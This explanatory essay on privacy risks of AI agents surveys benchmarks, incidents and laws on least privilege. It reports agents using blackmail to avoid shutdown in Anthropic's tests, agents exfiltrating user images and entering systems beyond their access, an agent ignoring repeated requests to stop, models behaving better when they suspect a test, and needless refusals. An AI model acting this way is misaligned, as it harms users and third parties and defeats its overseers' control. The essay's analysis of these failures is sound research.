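| Type of information | Balances, income and spending | Balances, income and spending |
| Terms of transmission | In private, for his own use | In a work channel that colleagues could read |

The reports differ on the cause. Mint says the agent confused chat groups with similar names. According to Heute, the finance agent couldn't use Slack but could message the agent that used it. The Slack agent treated the company's executive channel as a sensible place for the report because the finance agent had the title "CFO". Mac wrote that nobody had prompted the post, and later wrote that the agent "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Both statements could be true if he had asked for a report without making clear where it should go.

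Mint describes a similar but much less serious mistake with names. A mother asked Meta's Muse to organise her son's birthday party, and it merged two invited children who had the same first name. She checked the guest list and corrected the mistake. Mac's agents did more damage because they had his bank data and could post it where his colleagues would see it.

Mac had already limited what each agent could do. SpaceXAI introduced Grok Bot's bank connection on 26 September, and PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) reports that it is read-only and does not give Grok the customer's bank login. These limits kept the agent from moving his money, but it could still disclose any balance it read. He had also given bank access and Slack access to separate agents, but this failed because the agents could exchange messages.

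If Heute's account is right, blocking those messages would have prevented the leak and still let Mac have his monthly report. Disconnecting the bank would also have prevented the leak, but Mac would have lost the report. Afterwards, Mac turned off all his personal connectors for the time being.

A restriction also has to cover every way of taking the restricted action. One woman told Mint that her agent, from a start-up called Instinct, normally sends her a link for approval before paying by credit card. It bought her a bikini without approval because she had store credit, which the approval step did not cover.

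Restrictions can work well when separate software enforces them. Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack* describes research by NewCore, a security company whose employees' agents reach work services through a gateway. The gateway rejects any request that the user doesn't approve within three minutes. Over five days, it blocked all 31 unapproved requests that two Grok Bots made for services including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar.

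Telling the agent to stop was less effective. A NewCore employee rejected its offers of recurring tasks four times in one afternoon, and the agent said it would stop making them. The next morning it again tried to open her connected apps, so its promise was no substitute for a limit on its access. xAI said the requests came from a background check-in feature, which organisations can now turn off. NewCore has an interest in showing that its gateway works, and the blocked requests do not show that the agents would have disclosed anything.

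### How often models misjudge an audience

Mac's case can't show how common such mistakes are. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how well eight models choose what to disclose about ten invented people. The people's profiles averaged 147 facts each, on matters such as health, money, housing and relationships.

A model received all the facts about a person as stored memories, and then had to write to someone on that person's behalf. Each person had about 45 of these tasks. In one, the model asks a financial adviser to help Douglas Perry plan his investments. The adviser needs to know Perry's age, income and employment status, but not that he has high blood pressure. When the model books a medical check-up for Perry, the doctor needs to know about his blood pressure but not his income.

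The researchers had GPT-5 decide which facts suited each task, answering as three kinds of people: someone very protective of their privacy, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. They scored only the facts on which all three agreed, so the test leaves out many cases that people might argue about. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which facts each message revealed.

Each model did every task five times. The table shows the share of the facts that each model revealed at least once in a message where they didn't belong, and the average share of the necessary facts that it included.

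| Model | Facts revealed where they did not belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked least partly because it said least, and it left out more than half of what the recipients needed.

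The measure behind GPT-5's 25.1% counts a fact as leaked if it appears in even one unsuitable message out of as many as 200 or so, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the model's messages contained a leak. Small chances add up across messages as they do across hostile emails. If the messages are independent, a fact with a 0.25% chance of appearing in each one has about a 10% chance of leaking at least once in 40. A model that seldom leaks a fact in any one message can therefore still reveal a good deal about someone who uses it every day.

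GPT-5's leaks accumulated in this way, from 0.1% of the facts after one task to 9.6% after 40. Repeating each task five times raised the share to 25.1%. The share would have stayed at 9.6% if GPT-5 had leaked the same facts every time, and would have risen to about 40% if every fact had been equally likely to leak and the five runs had been independent. The actual result is between the two, so which facts leak depends a good deal on chance. A user who finds nothing wrong in one draft can't assume that the next will be safe.

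Models often chose the right subject but couldn't tell which details the recipient needed. An assistant writing to the patient's physiotherapist might rightly mention her heart condition but also mention an old episode of depression. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve this, because the models tended to respond by sharing nearly everything or nearly nothing. Privacy violations also increased as the researchers gave the models more facts about each person.

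Because of this pattern, limiting the model to memories on the relevant subject would prevent the most obvious leaks but still allow many others. If the software had loaded only Perry's financial memories for the letter to his adviser, the letter could not have mentioned his blood pressure. But the model would still have had all his financial details, including any that the adviser did not need.

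*GateMem* (2026) tested assistants whose memory several people share. Filtering the memory with an explicit policy reduced many of the risks, but some replies revealed part of the protected information. In one medical example, the system restricted its answer but still confirmed what type of chart it was protecting. Models could also become so cautious that they withheld information the person asking was entitled to.

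CIMemories has weaknesses as a measurement. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of its memories make sense only together, and that much of the published dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. GPT-5 was tested against a standard it had set itself, which may have helped its score. The test also gives a model every memory at once, whereas some assistants retrieve only those that seem relevant. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

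Further training can greatly improve a model's judgement about when disclosure is appropriate. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes one method. Before the training, a small Qwen model leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks in CIMemories. After the training, it leaked less than 5%.

According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start to bring up private memories where they don't belong, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An update meant only to make an assistant more useful could therefore make it worse at protecting users' privacy, even if the developer gives it no access to new data.

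### Training images that agents posted online

Mac had given his agents the information that they disclosed, and he wanted them to use it for him. People have less control once a developer has copied their information into its own research systems. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online. Reports of the disclosure describe the following sequence:

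1. People uploaded images to ChatGPT from accounts that let OpenAI train on their data, as personal accounts do by default.
2. OpenAI removed the account details and used a filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*.
3. OpenAI stored the images for training, and some of its agents were able to reach them.
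4. Those agents sent data from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites, as Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reports. In 53 instances that OpenAI has identified, they posted users' images to image-hosting sites.
5. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to remove the images. It had removed most of them by the time of the disclosure and was still trying to remove the rest.

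The image-hosting sites did not list the links publicly, so strangers were less likely to find them. But anyone who had a link could presumably open it. OpenAI said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

The users had agreed, at most, to let OpenAI improve its models with their images. Posting the images changed the recipient and the terms of transmission, so it violated contextual integrity even if nobody opened the links. The images had also moved from one route to another, from training data that OpenAI had collected to data that an agent could read and send out while it worked.

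OpenAI says it cannot link the images back to accounts because the account details were removed. This protects the users by making it harder for anyone to find out who uploaded the images. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* reports that it also prevented OpenAI from notifying the users. The images may still identify people, since a photograph can show a face. Constantin reports that three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details.

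According to Constantin, OpenAI declined to confirm whether any real people appear in the images. It gave no dates for the posts, except that the leaks came before the safeguards it added after a security incident in July. PetaPixel reports that OpenAI also declined to explain how it knew that users had supplied the images. Neither Mills nor PetaPixel reports why the agents posted the images or whether anyone opened the links. An agent might upload an image because an online tool needs a web address for it, but this is a guess. OpenAI says it has found 53 instances "to date" and that the full investigation could take months, so the total could rise.

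Narrower access to data would have prevented this leak, because an agent can't post an image it can't access. Business customers and people who had opted out of training were already protected this way. OpenAI might have been able to protect everyone else by using their images only in training runs where the model couldn't send anything out.

Withholding images from an agent prevents it from leaking them more reliably than restricting its internet access does. The restriction makes a leak less likely, but the agent may get round it. OpenAI's agents have entered an Australian Medicare portal and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached data that nobody had given them.

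Keeping business data out of training does not protect it while an agent is using it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, told Mills that an agent with access to a company's sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while following an employee's instruction. The company cannot simply withhold that information if the agent needs it for the task.

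### Blackmail in a fictional inbox

OpenAI's review of its agents began with the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company first treated mainly as a security breach. According to Mills, it later concluded that the break-in was part of a broader pattern of models using misaligned strategies to complete difficult tasks. An agent that behaves this way could also use private information to reach its goal. Anthropic had tested that possibility in experiments it published in June 2025.

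In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave models access to the email of an invented company and let them send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair. It could accept the shutdown, argue against it or threaten to reveal what it had read. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an earlier version from Anthropic's report on Claude 4, in which an engineer was responsible for replacing the model.

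The researchers tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one version, the model faced replacement and the company's plans conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. VentureBeat reports that leading models then resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of cases, with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash having the highest rate. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the results. Grok 3 Beta, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was risky and unethical, and then that it might be the most effective option.

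Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived. It deliberately gave the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and says that they generally preferred ethical ways when they had them. Fortune (2025) also notes that the tests limited the models' choices. When the researchers left out the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception. The researchers had also put the news of the shutdown and a damaging secret about the person behind it in the same small set of emails, a combination few real mailboxes would contain.

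The rate of blackmail in ordinary use would depend on two things:

P(blackmail) = P(situation arises) × P(blackmail, given the situation)

The experiments estimated only the last term. If one assistant in a million ever faced such a situation, a rate of 96% would mean about one case of blackmail for every million assistants. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast. It is a weaker reason to ignore the result, because an assistant that reads more of a company's mail is more likely to come across both a threat to its task and a secret it could use.

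The models may also have treated the scenario as a story or a test. To check, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Suspecting a test seems to have made the model behave better, although what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

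Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Better training may explain the improvement. But the scenario was widely publicised, and a model might behave well because it recognises it, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar scenarios. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested.

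In 2025 Anthropic said it knew of no real deployment in which a model had deliberately chosen a harmful action in this way. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents broke into systems or sent data out during training and testing, so Anthropic's statement no longer describes AI agents in general. But these disclosures are not evidence that an assistant has blackmailed its user.

Narrower access would have prevented the threat in Anthropic's scenario, because an agent that could read only customers' enquiries would not have learned about the affair. In other scenarios, though, models helped with corporate espionage, which required confidential documents but no secrets about anyone's private life. Narrower access removes some means of doing harm, but it does not reduce the model's tendency to use those that remain.

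Even without permission to send email, the agent could have threatened the executive in a daily summary, if it still wrote one for him. He might have taken the threat less seriously, though, because the agent could no longer have sent the secret to his wife or his colleagues.

A company can also narrow an email agent's access only so far, because the agent usually has to read a message to find out whether it is private. The company could have a separate program screen the mail first and hold back anything personal. That program would still read the private messages, but it would not need a goal of its own or permission to write to anyone.

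## Limiting access and what it costs

An email agent has to read some mail, so developers and users must decide how much access to grant and how to prevent harm from it. Many security researchers would give an agent only the access its current task needs. Developers of personal agents tend to grant more and rely on approvals and automated checks to stop harmful actions.

### The two positions

The case for narrow access rests on least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the rule to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Companies settled for giving employees permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a new set of permissions each time. This protection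 doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, because even a highly capable agent can't misuse a credential it never received.

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* argues that agents must work autonomously because "their independent operation is exactly what makes them valuable", but that people should keep control before high-stakes decisions. In Anthropic's example, an agent managing expenses notices that a company is overspending on software. The company would probably want to approve any cancellations, but an agent confined to one requested task might never have noticed the overspending.

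The two sides agree on a good deal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to exploitation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports least privilege but accepts that it is harder to apply to agents, because they are useful for their flexibility. The two sides differ mainly on what an agent should be able to read before it receives a request.

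### Rescheduling the dentist

Suppose the patient from the earlier examples has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday and asks her assistant to move it to a morning the following week. Under least privilege, the assistant would get roughly this:

| | What the task needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The dentist's confirmation and any replies | The rest of the mailbox |
| Calendar | The dentist entry, and which mornings are free | The titles, guests and notes of other entries |
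| Actions | Emailing the dentist and moving one entry | Writing to anyone else, deleting mail or changing other entries |
| Time | Until the dentist confirms, or three days at most | Permanent access |

Software would have to enforce these limits at several points. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs them, the details of each request, the data that comes back, and the authority an agent passes to another agent. Here, the mail tool would refuse any recipient except the dentist, and the calendar tool would return "busy" instead of "cardiology".

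Existing permissions are often too coarse to give an AI assistant only the data it needs. Google lets an app request only the free and busy times in a calendar, but its permission to read Gmail messages covers the whole mailbox. A developer who wanted a narrower limit would have to add it in their own software, and would still hold a credential for all the user's mail.

A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. The assistant could email the dentist, which requires permission to send mail, or use the dentist's website, which requires a browser and the patient's login. Neither set contains the other, so someone has to judge which is safer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports more than one smallest set for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and calendars, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services.

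Agents are unreliable at choosing the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

The patient would get her new appointment, but the assistant could no longer detect related problems. It wouldn't see an email from the hospital saying she should tell her dentist about a new blood thinner. It might book a slot at 11 on a day when she has to be across the city at noon, because the calendar tool hides the locations of her other appointments. Once its access expired, it couldn't tell her if the dentist cancelled.

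### Which route each limit closes

The available limits protect different routes, so a strong limit on one may leave the others open.

| Limit | Training data | Access at use time | Memory | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-scoped permissions | Leaves less to collect | Narrows it | Leaves less to remember | Narrows it |
| User approval | No effect | Little effect if reading needs no approval | No effect | Checks the actions it covers |
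| Separate memories | No effect | No effect | Keeps each part of life apart | No effect |
| On-device processing | Keeps data from the developer | The model still reads it | Can stay on the device | No effect |
| Private cloud processing | Keeps data from the developer, if the system works as described | The model still reads it | Can stay on the device | No effect |

Separate memories would let the patient keep her health out of conversations about work, but a work assistant then wouldn't know why she can't travel on Thursday. The separation has to cover messages between agents too, as Shane Mac's bank report showed.

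On-device processing usually means using a smaller model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model with 3 billion parameters would have a loss about 8% higher than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla if both trained on the same text. Developers can narrow that gap with better training, but a phone can't run the largest models.

Private cloud processing avoids that limit. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider can see users' requests, as Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges. Meta's Incognito Chat runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the rest. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, the model can read a query there without exposing it to Meta's engineers, logs or commercial systems. The server doesn't keep the conversation, so the user's device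 sends the earlier messages again with each new request, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp launches Incognito Chat for private AI conversations*.

Users still have to trust that the servers run the software the company describes. Apple publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute so that researchers can inspect it, and Meta says outsiders can verify its system through public logs. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of those logs in May. The firm found 30 still in their initial state and 10 that nobody had set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders can verify Meta's system, but it doesn't show that Meta could read the chats.

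Private processing can also encourage people to let a model read more. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announces a planned feature, Side Chat, that will use the messages in any WhatsApp conversation to help the user with it. Meta's staff may never see those messages, but a model will read them and could still give the user misleading advice about a friend.

### Whether people read what they approve

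User approval works only if people pay attention and can recognise a harmful request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

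Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents can work longer without interruption. Even so, the gap is large. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

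People seem to do better when approval requests are fewer and clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions in plain language, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model approved some actions and sent the rest to participants, they blocked 53.9%.

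A third group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. "Never" worked as intended, and 10 people chose it for private data.

Yan's study has weaknesses. Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome, since 88% of those who reviewed everything let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The session lasted only minutes, so the study can't show what happens after months of prompts.

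Approval prompts can also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how the information needed to judge an action may not be part of the action itself. For example, a request to email the dentist looks harmless unless the user knows the address came from a stranger's message.

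### Claude Duet's safeguards

Besides its ban on trades and bank transfers, Anthropic's Duet relies on approvals and automated checks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes how they work:

- Before a sensitive message, payment or deletion, Duet shows a card with the proposed action, its destination and its content. Nothing the agent reads can answer the card.
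- A separate program checks whether each action matches what the user intended.
- Another program looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages. It should always block full card numbers, but it lets health details through with explicit consent, and an instruction to send them can count as consent.
- Users type passwords into a form that sends them to the cloud browser in encrypted form, so the model never sees them.

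Such a card would have shown the Slack channel, so it might have stopped Mac's bank report, but only if he had read it. Anthropic acknowledges that too many requests "teach people to tap through them". It also says the check on outgoing messages can miss sensitive information or block harmless mail.

These safeguards mostly limit what Duet can do and disclose. They do much less to limit what it reads, because Duet needs a user's email and calendar for context, as CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* explains. They don't limit its memory much either. Disconnecting an app doesn't erase what Duet remembers from it. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reports that Duet's separate channels for different topics share one memory, so a patient who made one channel for health and another for work would still have both kinds of data in the same memory.

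Anthropic gives stricter advice for Cowork, another of its agents. It strongly advises against using Cowork's browser tools for tasks that involve sensitive information, which leaves users to apply least privilege themselves.

### Measured costs of using less data

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured how well web agents follow data minimisation, defined as using sensitive information only when a task needs it. Agents attempted 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. Each task came with private text that was only partly relevant. In one, a chat between colleagues covered a code change and someone's upcoming absence, and the agent had to comment on the code without mentioning the absence.

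The researchers then told the agents not to use irrelevant sensitive details and showed them examples. This reduced leaks, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, before and after | Tasks without a leak, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5%, 41.5% | 63.8%, 91.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2%, 38.6% | 88.2%, 93.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0%, 30.9% | 90.2%, 93.5% |

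The instruction prevented about 68 leaks by GPT-4o, but the model also completed about 10 fewer tasks. Claude also completed about 10 fewer tasks, but the instruction prevented only about eight leaks because Claude had leaked little without it. Most of the lost tasks were needless refusals, such as declining to comment on a post. All of these models are old, and newer ones may lose fewer tasks.

The instruction left the irrelevant details in the context window, so this did not test the effect of withholding them. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried having another model remove the details first, but the results were unsatisfactory. *GapLeak* (2026) similarly finds that instructions based on least privilege only partly reduce disclosure, because the agents can still reach the data, and that these instructions make agents complete fewer tasks.

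Architectural limits also make agents less capable. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions, completed somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected system. None of these tests measures the loss of unrequested help, so an assistant that moves a dentist appointment as asked but misses a warning about a blood thinner would get full marks.

### When more context makes a system safer

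Broader access can also help an assistant recognise danger. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about the safe dose of a painkiller is in crisis. An assistant without memory would treat the question as routine. But suppose the user wrote last week that she saw no point in going on, and that people in crisis are 50 times as likely as others to have written such a message. An assistant that remembers it should put the chance that she is in crisis at about 5%, which is high enough to ask how she is before answering.

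Access to old mail can help detect fraud in the same way. If the patient gets a bill in her dentist's name with new bank details, an assistant that can compare it with earlier bills may notice the change. An assistant that can read only the new message has less information to judge it by.

Anthropic has some evidence that context improves safety checks. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were synthetic, but context matters in Mac's case too, because a program can't detect that a bank report is going to the wrong people without information about who can read the channel.

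Developers can give this context to a separate safety check without giving it to the agent. But using the same memory to notice distress carries a risk. Jain and Park found that stored profiles can make a model more sycophantic.

### What the law limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two rules that resemble least privilege. Under data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Under purpose limitation, it must specify that purpose and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with it. How much these rules restrict access depends on how broadly the company describes the purpose. An AI assistant needs to read only a few messages to move a dentist's appointment, but the company could justify letting it read a user's whole inbox if the purpose is to tell her what needs her attention.

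The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that data minimisation bars a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had brought the case against Meta. The court didn't set a maximum period, and the case was about advertising, so the ruling gives little guidance on what an assistant may read at its user's request.

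The GDPR also protects people such as the patient's daughter. The regulation doesn't cover the patient's own use of her mailbox, because that is a personal activity, but the company that processes the daughter's messages still needs a legal basis. The daughter can object or ask for a copy of her data, but first she has to find out which company has it.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, requires companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" to get users' consent before combining personal data from a core service, such as Google Search, with data from their other services. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for ads. The Commission's first list of gatekeepers, in 2023, included Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.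 The rule also relies on the user's consent, which doesn't protect the people who write to her.

Training may fall outside the rule even for a gatekeeper. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It reasoned that putting posts from both services into a training set did not combine data about a particular person. The ruling came in an urgent proceeding about public posts, so it did not settle whether a company may train on private messages.

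The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the limits vary by state. California requires a company's use of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which the company collected it, or to another compatible purpose. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of sharing the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular illness. The case shows that this limit can apply to hints about someone's health, but a settlement doesn't bind other courts. California's law also excludes much publicly available information, the source of most of developers' training text.

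Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is stricter. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested, and may process sensitive data, such as health information, only where strictly necessary. A company would struggle to justify training a general model on the patient's email under this law, but could more easily justify an always-on assistant, because she asked for it.

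### Rules that move data to competitors

Other laws require companies to release data. The GDPR gives people a right to receive the data they have given one company and send it to another. The Digital Markets Act goes further and requires gatekeepers to provide continuous, real-time access to a user's data when the user authorises it. These rules can weaken lock-in, but they also create more copies of the data.

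In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features that its own Gemini uses. If competitors get the same access to a phone, people will have more assistants to choose from, and more companies will be able to ask for the data on it. Any of those companies could then receive the patient's messages from her daughter with only the patient's permission. The GDPR requires that data portability not harm the rights of others, but it doesn't explain how to separate one person's mail from everyone else's.

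Portability rules can avoid giving the largest companies more data. The EU's Data Act lets the owner of a connected device, such as a thermostat, send its data to another company, but doesn't allow a gatekeeper to receive data under that right. Regulators could also limit how much data an assistant receives in a transfer. For example, a new assistant may need to know that the patient prefers morning appointments without needing every message the old assistant learned this from.
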